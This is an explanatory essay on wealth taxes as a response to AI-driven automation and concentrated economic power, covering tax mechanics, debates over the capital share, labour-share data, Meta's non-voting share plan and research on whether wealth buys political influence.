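# Wealth Taxes as a Response to Concentrated Economic Power, and the History of Opposition to Taxation

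## What a wealth tax is and what it is meant to do

A wealth tax is a tax on a person's net worth, which is the value of everything they own minus everything they owe. It is usually charged every year and only on wealth above a threshold, though a government can also charge it just once. Twelve European countries had an annual wealth tax in 1990, and most have since dropped it. The United States has never had one. The idea has returned to politics as the largest fortunes have grown, and artificial intelligence has given its supporters another argument, that if machines come to do most of the work, income may flow to the people who own them. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that AI threatens existing tax bases by reducing the demand for human labour, and that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour. Taxing large fortunes is one obvious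 way to make that shift.

### Wealth, income and capital

Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes at a given date, while income is what it receives over a period. The median US household had a net worth of nearly $193,000 at the end of 2022, according to a Federal Reserve survey reported by Rugaber (2023). A household with $193,000 might own a house worth $330,000, owe $210,000 on its mortgage and have $73,000 in a retirement account. Its income might be $75,000 a year in wages, plus whatever the account earns. In *Progressive Wealth Taxation*, the economists Saez and Zucman (2019) measure wealth as the market value of assets minus debts, and leave out both future wages and future Social Security benefits.

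Elon Musk is at the other end of the distribution. Equitable Growth's *Is Taxing Wealth Possible?*, a 2026 column from a US think tank that favours such taxes, put his fortune at around $800 billion, or 2.8% of US GDP. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was 2.3% of GDP in 1913. *Taxing Wealth Makes Sense, But It Won't Fix Our Economy*, by the economist Mazzucato (2026), notes that Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX began trading on the stock exchange. Wages hardly matter at this scale. If shares worth $1 trillion rise by 5% in a year, their owner is $50 billion richer but owes no US income tax on the gain until the shares are sold.

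Capital, in the strict sense, is the stock of buildings, machines and software that an economy uses to produce things. Economists often use "capital" and "wealth" interchangeably, but the two can grow at different rates. Saez and Zucman find that US household wealth rose from about 270% of national income in the mid-1970s to more than 500% in 2018, while the cost of replacing the capital stock stayed near 250%. Most of the rise therefore came from higher asset prices. Some price rises reflect better businesses, while others reflect greater power over customers. For example, a monopoly that sets its own prices is worth more to its owners than the same monopoly under price regulation, and consumers pay the difference. When a patent expires, the owner's wealth from it falls to zero and production becomes cheaper.

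The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. If a country earns $100 and $65 of it is pay for work, the capital share is 35%. The household above lives mainly on pay and Musk on income from assets, though the household also owns a few assets through its retirement account. So whether a rising capital share makes a few people richer depends on who owns the assets.

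### How a wealth tax differs from other taxes

Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares in a company that pays no dividends. Over a year, the shares rise 8%, to $10.8 billion. The founder sells nothing and borrows $20 million against the shares to live on.

| Tax | What it falls on | What the founder owes for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income tax | Interest, dividends, rents and realised gains | Nothing |
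| Capital gains tax (one kind of capital income tax) | The rise in an asset's value, usually at sale | Nothing until a sale |
| Inheritance or estate tax | Wealth that passes to others at death | Nothing until death |
| Corporate profit tax | The company's profit | Nothing directly; the company pays |
| Consumption tax | Spending | A percentage of $20 million |
| Annual wealth tax at 2% | Net worth, every year | About $216 million, before any exemption |
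| One-off levy at 5% | Net worth at a set date | About $539 million, once |

Supporters of a wealth tax argue mainly that the income tax misses unrealised gains, which are gains on assets the owner has not sold. Equitable Growth estimates that these gains made up 41% of the wealth of the richest 1% of Americans in 2019. An owner who borrows instead of selling can go a whole lifetime without paying income tax on them. When the owner dies, a US rule called stepped-up basis erases the income tax on those gains, because heirs may treat the asset as if they had bought it at its value on that day.

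Governments could also fix the taxes that miss the founder. A mark-to-market tax, for example, taxes gains every year, whether or not the owner sells. In Equitable Growth's example, a portfolio grows from $90 million to $100 million, and a 10% tax on the gain raises $1 million, the same as a 1% tax on the final value. In a year without gains, only the wealth tax is due. The OECD (2018), an organisation of mostly rich countries, found only limited arguments for adding a wealth tax to well-designed taxes on capital income and inheritance, but stronger ones for using it as an imperfect substitute where those taxes are weak or missing.

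Inheritance taxes are the closest to a wealth tax in what they tax, but they apply only when someone dies. The OECD calculates that a 0.5% annual tax on a constant fortune adds up to 20% of it over 40 years, the same as a 20% inheritance tax, ignoring interest. The annual tax also treats built and inherited fortunes alike. A corporate profit tax affects both founders and households with retirement accounts, since both own shares. A consumption tax reaches capital income only when the owner spends it, so it does little about a fortune kept for the control it gives. Local property taxes are a partial wealth tax that Americans already pay, but they don't deduct mortgage debt, and they miss most of what the very rich own. *Taxing Our Wealth* (Scheuer and Slemrod, 2020) cites an estimate that main homes make up 62% of the gross assets of the middle three-fifths of US households by wealth, and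 8% for the top 1%.

In theory, a surprise one-off levy on existing wealth does not change people's behavior as an annual tax can, because they have no chance to respond to it. California's Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, was a proposal for a one-off 5% tax on fortunes above $1 billion. The theoretical advantage depends on both the surprise and the promise not to repeat the levy. Scheuer and Slemrod point out that one-off war taxes have often turned into lasting ones, and people who expect a second levy will behave as they would under an annual tax.

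### Converting a wealth tax into an income tax

Wealth tax rates sound low next to income tax rates, and a short calculation shows why the comparison misleads. Let a fortune W earn a return r, counting both cash income and growth in value. Its income for the year is rW. A wealth tax at rate t takes tW. As a fraction of income the tax is

tW / rW = t / r.

A 2% wealth tax on a $1 million asset is $20,000 a year. If the asset returns 4%, the tax takes half of the $40,000 income; if it returns 20%, the tax takes a tenth of the $200,000 income. When the tax rate exceeds the rate of return, the tax takes more than the whole income and the fortune shrinks. Scheuer and Slemrod calculate that a dollar earning 7% a year grows to $7.61 in 30 years without the tax, but falls to 74 cents with an 8% annual wealth tax. Owners also pay any income tax they owe on the return. The OECD calculated that in France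 and Spain, under the 2016 rules, the two taxes together could take more than the entire real return on an additional investment.

*An Annual Wealth Tax* (Boadway and Pestieau, 2021) calls a wealth tax and a tax on capital income roughly equivalent, and the choice between them would matter little if every asset earned the same return. But returns differ, so a flat wealth tax takes a larger share of the income from low-return assets. *Use It or Lose It* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two brothers who have $100 million each. Fredo earns nothing on his money and Michael earns 20%. To raise $5 million from capital income, the government needs a 25% rate, and Michael pays all of it. A 2.5% wealth tax raises the same sum, with each brother paying $2.5 million. Michael ends the year 15% richer than Fredo under the income tax and about 20% richer under the wealth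 tax.

Guvenen and colleagues see this as a benefit because money gradually moves to people who use it well. But their model replaces a capital income tax with a broad wealth tax, and they caution against applying it directly to proposals that would add a tax on billionaires. The same effect is awkward for anyone worried about automation, because if AI gives a few owners very high returns, a flat wealth tax takes a smaller share of their income than of anyone else's, at least while those returns last. How much this matters depends on why the returns are high.

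The normal return is the minimum return needed to make someone undertake an investment. It compensates the saver for waiting. If people will put money into a factory for 4% a year but not for less, the normal return is 4%, and a tax that leaves them with 2% may mean that nobody builds the factory. A wealth tax falls on the normal return because the bill is the same whether the asset does well or badly. Most concerns about the tax's economic cost stem from this effect on the normal return.

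A rent is the part of an investment's return above the normal rate, such as profit from a monopoly, a patent or luck. Because the investor would have gone ahead without it, a government can tax a rent without discouraging the investment. A wealth tax is a poor way to do this. In Scheuer and Slemrod's example, everyone earns at least 3% and some people also earn excess profits. A 3% wealth tax takes all of the normal return and none of the excess, whereas a capital income tax takes some of both. However, if buyers expect a company's rents to last, they bid up its shares. The owner isn't taxed on that windfall when it arrives, but then pays wealth tax on the higher value every year.

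The incidence of a tax refers to who ends up poorer because of it, which may not be the person who sends the payment. A company can pay a corporate tax, for example, but the loss falls on its shareholders, workers or customers. The simplest guess about a wealth tax is that the billionaires who pay it also bear it. But if the tax reduces saving, businesses may end up with less equipment per worker, and wages may fall in the long run. The size of this effect remains highly controversial.

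### The argument in six premises

The case for a wealth tax as a response to automation needs all of the following.

1. Automation concentrates wealth. As machines replace workers, the gains go mostly to a small group of owners.
2. Concentrated wealth is power. A very large fortune gives its owner influence over politics or markets that other citizens lack.
3. A feasible rate reduces it. Some rate that a government might really adopt is high enough to shrink the largest fortunes or slow their growth, and to reduce the power that comes with them.
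4. The economic cost is bearable. Lost investment, lost wages and lost new companies do not outweigh the benefit.
5. Governments can collect the tax. They can find the assets, value them and keep avoidance and evasion (legal and illegal ways of reducing the bill) within limits.
6. Voters and legislatures will pass the tax and keep it.

An argument that depends on many premises can be weak even if each one looks sound. If six premises each have an 80% probability and are independent, the probability that all of them hold is about 26%. These figures are only an illustration, and the premises behind a wealth tax are not in fact independent. If the rich can escape the tax at no cost, it will not discourage investment, so poor collection makes the economic cost look smaller. The more political power a fortune brings, the stronger the case for taxing it, but the more able its owner is to block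 the tax. Scheuer and Slemrod also worry that a wealth tax might push the wealthy to become more active in politics to lower their bills.

A reliable wealth tax works across the plausible range of circumstances: with fast or slow automation, with fortunes in listed shares or in private companies that are hard to value, and under governments that dislike the tax as well as those that introduced it. This is a stronger claim than that the tax can work, and much of the public dispute overlooks the difference. *Failures of Wealth Taxation* (Edwards and Michel 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that wealth taxes raise little revenue, add complexity, drive capital abroad and slow growth. Equitable Growth answers that Spain and Switzerland have designed effective and durable ones. A few durable cases show that the tax can work, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

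### Three aims

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, criticize lawmakers for asking which tax to adopt before asking what it should accomplish. They are writing about taxes on AI itself, but the criticism also applies to wealth taxes. Supporters want a wealth tax to raise revenue, reduce inequality and limit the power of the very rich, and they often speak as if one tax rate would serve all three goals equally well.

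Revenue from a wealth tax depends on large fortunes continuing to exist. Saez and Zucman estimated that a 1% tax on the wealth of the richest 0.1% of Americans would have raised about $120 billion in 2019 with perfect enforcement, or 0.6% to 0.7% of national income. At that rate, a fortune that grows by 7% a year would still grow by about 6%. Reducing inequality takes higher rates, which shrink the wealth left to tax. In a simulation by Saez and Zucman, a 3% tax on wealth above $1 billion, in force since 1982, would have cut the share of US wealth held by the 400 richest people in 2018 from about 3.5% to about 2%, and a 10% tax would have cut it to about 1%. They have elsewhere defended rates above the one that raises the most money, to prevent what they call an "oligarchic drift". Such rates would leave a government less money for programs it had promised to fund from the tax, such as health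 care.

Reducing inequality also does not necessarily reduce the power of the rich. A billionaire who moves half a fortune into a private foundation but still directs it has less personal wealth and may have about as much influence. For this reason, Saez and Zucman suggest that a wealth tax might need to cover wealth pledged to charity while the original owner still controls it. Conversely, strict limits on campaign donations could reduce the political power of the rich without reducing their wealth.

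## Whether automation concentrates income and wealth

Automation could concentrate wealth by raising the capital share, the portion of income that goes to owners of assets, or by concentrating ownership of those assets among fewer people. Either can happen without the other. If every citizen held an equal stake in every company, incomes would be fairly equal even with a capital share of 90%.

### Piketty's claim and the standard objection

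In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate on its own. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns because large investors can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns. In his view, unless governments redistribute heavily, inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

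Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes unequal only if that asset earns a large part of all income. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, with hardly any effect on income inequality. Piketty's argument therefore also required capital's share of income to rise as the rich accumulated capital. Most economists think accumulation has instead lowered that share, because capital and labour have been complements, so each is more useful when there is more of the other. For example, a worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As hammers become plentiful, owning one earns less, and the workers who can use them become more valuable.

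The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Suppose a country has a capital share of 35%. Now capital per worker doubles and technology stays the same. The ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

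2^((σ − 1)/σ),

where σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.6, the return on each unit of capital falls by 68% relative to wages. Owners have twice as much capital, but their income relative to workers' is only 0.63 times what it was, and the capital share falls to about 25%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the return falls by only 37% relative to wages. The ratio then rises by a factor of 1.26 and the capital share reaches about 40%. At an elasticity of exactly one, the share stays at 35%.

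Most of the evidence puts the elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also note that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty's evidence for an elasticity above one came from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when the capital stock and the capital share were low. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, which could explain the low share.

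These estimates describe what happens when people accumulate more of the same kind of capital. Automation is different because a machine that takes over a task moves income directly from workers to owners, and it can do so even when the elasticity is below one. Krugman explains that the economist David Ricardo first welcomed the machinery of the Industrial Revolution but later concluded that it could lower wages even while raising total output. The evidence against Piketty's account of the past therefore applies less strongly to automation.

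### Trammell and Patel's argument

In a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel accept that Piketty was wrong about the past but argue that full automation would make him right about the future. They define full automation as having plentiful machines that can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and their wages might even be high.

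First, full automation removes the limit that falling returns place on accumulating capital. Robots that need no workers stay useful as they multiply, so their owners can keep adding more without lowering the return much. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%.

Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

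Trammell and Patel expect the Gini coefficient for income to rise above 0.75, because the poor and the rich own different things. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Company shares should gain much more from automation. The richest 1% own 54% of the public stock held by American households, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel infer from these figures that the Gini for stock ownership is well above 0.9.

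The argument so far relies only on who owns what today, and it implies that incomes will become more unequal, but not that ownership will become more concentrated. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a very high level, such as 0.95. For it to keep rising, the rich have to save a larger share of their income or earn higher returns, and Trammell and Patel expect both. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 5% a year and saves half of that income, while another has $10 billion, earns 8% and saves 90%. The smaller fortune grows by 2.5% a year and the larger by 7.2%. After 50 years, the second family is about 9,400 times as rich as the first, up from 1,000 times.

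One reason for the gap in returns is that small investors cannot buy into many of the fastest-growing companies, which are private and owned by their founders, early employees and large investors. According to Trammell and Patel, the part of US corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The sultan of Oman could invest in it directly, but an American with a retirement account could not. They attribute the trend mostly to technology that outsiders find hard to value. A company loses some of its advantage by explaining its technology to the public, so it prefers to sell shares to a few large investors who can examine the technology in private.

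Inheritance would also matter more. Today someone with no assets can save from wages, and founders of new companies can become richer than the heirs to old fortunes. Full automation would end both routes to wealth, since machines that somebody owns would do even the work of entrepreneurs. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to put more money in trusts that their heirs cannot quickly spend.

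Inequality would also grow between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods make their underused labour far more productive. If production no longer needed labour, a country's income would depend on the capital it already had. Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only around 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

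### How far the capital share could rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share but cautions that a rising share is very different from a share of 100%. In the example above, with an elasticity of 1.5, capital per worker must grow about a thousandfold before the capital share reaches 84%. Albrecht says the share can approach 100% only if machines and people become perfectly interchangeable or capital grows without limit.

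Albrecht sets out three scenarios. In Scenario A, capital and labour remain complements and the capital share stays at 30% to 40%, as in the past. In Scenario B, machines replace workers easily and the share climbs to perhaps 50%, 60% or 70%, but investors eventually stop adding capital because the return is too low. In Scenario C, the return never falls that far, capital grows forever, and labour's share goes to zero. He objects that Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution to Scenario C, although the economy might stay in Scenario B for a long time or for good.

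Obsolescence is his main reason for doubting Scenario C. The rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines worth much less. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, and savers want another 3% for waiting, the hardware has to yield 33% a year before anyone will buy more. Capital grows without limit only if the yield stays above 33% as it accumulates.

That is a high return by today's standards, but it may not be for self-replicating machines. A robot factory that can produce its own value in new robots every year yields 100%, well above 33%, while one that takes five years yields 20% and falls short. The progress that makes old chips worthless also lets a dollar of savings buy more computing power, a benefit that the 33% figure leaves out. Albrecht does discuss cheaper investment as an opposing effect, and he says he does not know which effect will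 be larger.

Scenario B may be enough to support the first premise. If the income Gini rose linearly with the capital share, from 0.42 at 35% to 0.75 at 100%, it would be about 0.6 at a capital share of 70%. By this rough calculation, the United States would be nearly as unequal as South Africa was in 2014. But Scenario B does weaken the policy part of the argument, because workers would still earn wages, which Albrecht argues a tax on capital would reduce.

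Demand could also limit the capital share. In a thought experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones imagines capital so abundant that it is free, like air, and earns nothing. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that if machines were free and could do everything people do, labour would be worth nothing either.

Trammell himself developed a better version of the idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods need a human by definition, such as a concert by human musicians. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services, and suppose that people value them at

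10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much total satisfaction as human services, but people tire of them. If labor (L) stays at 1, workers receive about 15% of all spending when capital (K) is 2.5, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. So as capital grows, a mild taste for human services could in principle give workers nearly all income.

Trammell doubts that demand for human services will support the labour share. Other things besides human labour will stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products, and countries may never stop buying weapons to outdo each other. Human services also take time that people could spend on better entertainment. His strongest point is that companies keep inventing new products. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than 50% of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20% today, because rivals invented new drinks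 instead of making more of the same one. The arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US GDP, so human performance would have to grow a lot to support the labour share. If most of the money went to a few star performers, typical workers would gain little.

### Who would own the machines

Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, objects that such forecasts stack one assumption on another. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says each of their many elements could change the prediction, so he rarely finds long-term forecasts a sufficient reason to act now. According to Albrecht, Krier also thinks the zero-labour outcome disappears if the assumptions change slightly. These objections are a good reason not to base a tax on what might happen in the 22nd century, but they apply less to the prediction that the capital share will rise, which needs fewer assumptions.

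Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the conclusion obviously follows from the premises, but that Trammell and Patel leave the most doubtful premises unstated. They assume that humans survive, stay in control of AI and keep owning most of the capital, and that everyone respects property rights even when one person owns a galaxy. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors, and by Trammell and Patel's reasoning about compound growth they would end up with nearly everything. He also faults Albrecht for asking how easily capital replaces labour in a scenario where it already has.

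His criticism of Albrecht is fair for the endpoint but not for the decades before it, the only period when a government could introduce a wealth tax under conditions at all like today's. His point about ownership is harder to answer. A tax on human fortunes would do little if humans no longer owned the capital, so the case for the tax depends on AI being powerful enough to replace workers but still under its owners' control.

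### The labour share so far

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The share stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until the early 2000s. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and the index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that it fell to about 52.4% in the third.

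Other measures of labour's share of income give different results. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) compares employees' pay with income across the whole economy. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, excludes taxes on production from that income. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, excludes taxes and depreciation, and argues that the claim that labour is losing to capital is wrong.

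| Measure | Share going to labour |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm business | 63.9% in early 2000; 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Employee compensation in gross domestic income | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026; 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929 |
| Haver Analytics, without taxes on production | 69% in 2000; 61% in 2022 |
| Michel, without taxes and depreciation | Close to its long-run average of 69% |

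Depreciation explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a company produces $100 of output, pays workers $55, loses $18 to depreciation, pays $7 in taxes and leaves $20 for its owners. It then switches to equipment that wears out faster, so depreciation rises to $20 and pay falls to $53. The ordinary labour share falls by two percentage points, but the owners still receive $20. Michel's measure is therefore better for judging whether owners are gaining at workers' expense. The difference between the two measures will matter more as companies spend more on chips that quickly become obsolete.

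Even so, Michel's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. He acknowledges that labour's share declined modestly after the early 2000s before recovering, and he was writing in June 2026, before the share hit record lows in the second and third quarters. The effect of AI also cannot be inferred from a long-run average near 69%. He adds, correctly, that workers can get richer while the capital share rises. This is a good answer to the fear that workers will become poor, but it does not address the concern that a few owners will become too powerful.

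The stronger objection to blaming AI is that most of the fall in the official figure happened before AI systems could do much office work. Haver Analytics, using data through the first quarter of 2026, found that an AI-driven fall had not happened yet. The two later quarters of decline are too few to show a cause.

Direct evidence on jobs is also limited. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in July 2026 that there was little evidence of job losses from AI across the economy, but some evidence that young people found it harder to enter certain occupations. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) also describes an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40% and improved quality by 18%. The weakest writers gained most, so AI that assists workers could narrow the gaps between their wages. In November,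 Barr still saw relatively little displacement, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

### Whether small investors stay shut out

Trammell and Patel's claim about private markets holds only while the fastest-growing companies stay private. They expect companies to have less reason to list their shares as wealth becomes more concentrated, because a few rich investors could supply nearly all the money. But they concede that AI could reverse this trend by making new technology easier to value or by pooling small savings. Companies that need enormous sums for computing may also still want to raise money from the public. Some very large private companies do list their shares. Mazzucato notes that SpaceX began trading on the stock exchange in June 2026.

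A listing does not close the gap in returns, however, because the public can buy shares only after the early growth. Suppose an AI developer's shares rise a hundredfold while it is private and then double after it lists. An early investor who keeps the shares ends up with 200 times the original stake, while someone who buys at the listing doubles their money. A listing also does little for people without savings. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of the public stock that households hold.

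Shares in AI developers may also be a poor measure of who gains from AI. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods they carried, not to the railway owners. Barr thinks AI could likewise become a cheap commodity, with small businesses and their customers sharing the gains. But he also describes how a few companies could stay ahead because they have the most data and computing power and can use their own AI to build the next model. Their shareholders would then collect a rent that competitors could not reduce.

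## What economic power is and which part a wealth tax reaches

The second premise is that concentrated wealth is power. "Economic power" can mean command over goods, control of companies, power over customers and suppliers, or influence on government. A large fortune often brings all of these, but each can also exist without a large fortune. A wealth tax affects some of them far more than others.

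### Four kinds of power

Command over goods is the ability to buy what other people make and to pay them to work. A wealth tax reduces this directly, since an owner who pays $1 billion has $1 billion less to spend. Net worth is an imperfect measure even of command over goods. A surgeon who earns $600,000 a year and spends all of it commands more goods than a retired couple living on $1 million of savings, but has no net worth to tax.

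Shareholders control a company by voting for its board, which hires and fires the chief executive. An heir with $10 billion in an index fund owns a small share of every large company but controls none of them, because the fund's manager usually casts the votes. Norway's government fund votes its shares in thousands of companies, but no individual owns it. A wealth tax applies in full to the heir's fortune but not to the Norwegian fund. It affects control only if owners have to sell voting shares to pay it.

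Market power is a company's ability to charge customers more, or pay suppliers less, than it could if it had serious competitors. Suppose a patented device costs a company $10 to make. At a price of $50 the company sells 10 million a year and earns $400 million, while at $30 it sells 15 million and earns $300 million, so it charges $50. If investors value the company at 20 times its profit, a 2% wealth tax costs a sole owner $160 million at the higher price and $120 million at the lower one. That leaves $240 million or $180 million, so the owner still prefers to charge $50. The price would be the same if the company belonged to millions of pension savers, none of them rich.

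Influence on government comes from donations, lobbying, ownership of newspapers or social networks, and the threat to move a business elsewhere. Trade unions have this influence without having billionaire members, and some billionaires never use theirs. A wealth tax reduces a person's influence only if a lack of money was limiting it, which is rarely true of people with the largest fortunes. A donor with $220 billion who puts $100 million into a campaign spends less than 0.05% of the fortune, and could easily spend the same amount after losing half of it.

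### Meta's agreement with Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13.4% of the company and controls about 60.6% of its votes. He holds mostly Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). If Meta had 100 shares, his 13.4 would carry 134 votes and everyone else's would carry 86.6. When he sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share.

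California's Proposition 40 would have charged Zuckerberg a one-off 5% of his net worth. ABC News' *Zuckerberg makes deal with Meta to help him pay billionaire tax* (2026) put the bill at more than $11 billion. In the 100-share example, selling 5% of his shares would have cut his votes from 60.7% to 59.3%, or slightly lower if he also sold shares to cover the income tax on the sale. He would lose his majority only after selling about 32% of his stake. If he sold 2% of his remaining shares every year to pay an annual tax, he would lose his majority in the twentieth year, or in the eighth if he sold 5%.

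When Meta buys back Class A shares, Zuckerberg's votes become a larger part of the total. Buybacks helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to its present level, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). That gain is several times the voting power he would have lost to a 5% levy.

*Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's talks with a committee of independent directors, as a shareholder lawsuit presents them. The committee found that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control", but named the tax as one of the main threats to his control. In August, he asked for 20 new non-voting shares for every existing share, which the committee called "excessive". Because 20 of every 21 shares would have carried no vote and there was no limit on sales, he could have sold 95% of his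 stake and kept all his votes. The committee offered a dividend of non-voting stock, large enough to cover his tax bill, that Meta would pay only if Proposition 40 passed. Zuckerberg wanted more because he did not want to negotiate again whenever another government proposed a similar tax.

Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, reports that the talks took eight months and 33 committee meetings. Under the October 2026 agreement, every shareholder would receive one non-voting Class C share for each share they hold. Zuckerberg could sell 20% of his new shares, or 10% of his total stake, at once. He could sell the other 80% only if he also sold or converted an equal number of voting shares. According to the lawsuit, the first 20% is worth about $23.8 billion, roughly twice the possible tax bill. He also agreed to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its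 headquarters, for eight years unless circumstances changed. The committee thought it "crucial" that he work close to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's advanced AI group.

The agreement would have fully protected his votes from a one-off levy, but it would protect them from a 2% annual tax for only about five years. By then he would have used up the freely saleable shares, and he would have to start giving up votes unless the board created more non-voting shares.

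The tax was not the only reason for the new shares. Management forecast that Meta would raise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI over several years, and Zuckerberg told the committee that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. Meta kept defending the plan in court after voters rejected Proposition 40 in November. The case is therefore weak evidence that a wealth tax alone would lead companies to create such shares, but better evidence that a founder with enough votes can separate ownership from control when the two begin to conflict.

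Company law may be a stronger check on Zuckerberg's control than the tax would have been. *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026) reports that a Delaware court has merged ten shareholder lawsuits accusing Zuckerberg and the directors of breaching their duties, and will hear the case in April. Meta replies that its board approved the plan unanimously on the advice of independent directors, but it has agreed not to issue the shares while the case continues. The same court has already blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet company, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. A legislature that wanted to reduce founders' control could also limit their voting rights directly, for example by making their extra votes expire after ten years.

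### Whether wealth buys political influence

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. He estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. In 2014 he and Page put the views of the middle and the affluent and the positions of 43 interest groups into one statistical model. Going from the lowest to the highest support among the affluent raised the chance of a change by 76 percentage points. The same increase among people in the middle raised it by 3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Together, the three factors explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

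The "affluent" in this study are not rich. According to Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes three other political scientists, who found that the affluent and the middle class agree more than 90% of the time, and that the affluent win only slightly more often when the two groups disagree.

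Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, accepts that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but claims that this is because the affluent want them too. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, questions whether the data can support such a causal claim.

Enns makes this objection more precise. To separate the groups, Gilens had run a test using only policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Some invented figures illustrate the problem.

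| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The more popular policy in each pair of rows, the top two and the bottom two, is more likely to pass. If a researcher sorts all four rows by support among the poor, the average chance of passing is 35% at every level of support. If the researcher sorts them by support among the affluent, the average rises from 25% to 35% to 45%. These averages fit two explanations equally well. Either only the affluent have influence, or both groups have equal influence and the policies that the affluent prefer get an extra 10 percentage points from some other source.

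Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a true coefficient of 0.164 each. Gilens's method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to his published results of 0.02 and 0.46. But when Enns simulated a government that followed only the affluent, the method corrected for the paradox still found about equal influence for both groups. The two groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whom the government follows.

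The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that this changes the political conclusion very much. He points out in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026) that policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns replies that this is not clearly an advantage. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health program for older Americans. A higher chance of passing such a cut would hardly have helped the affluent, since about 83% of them didn't support it. Enns suggests that business groups or the super-rich might explain the difference.

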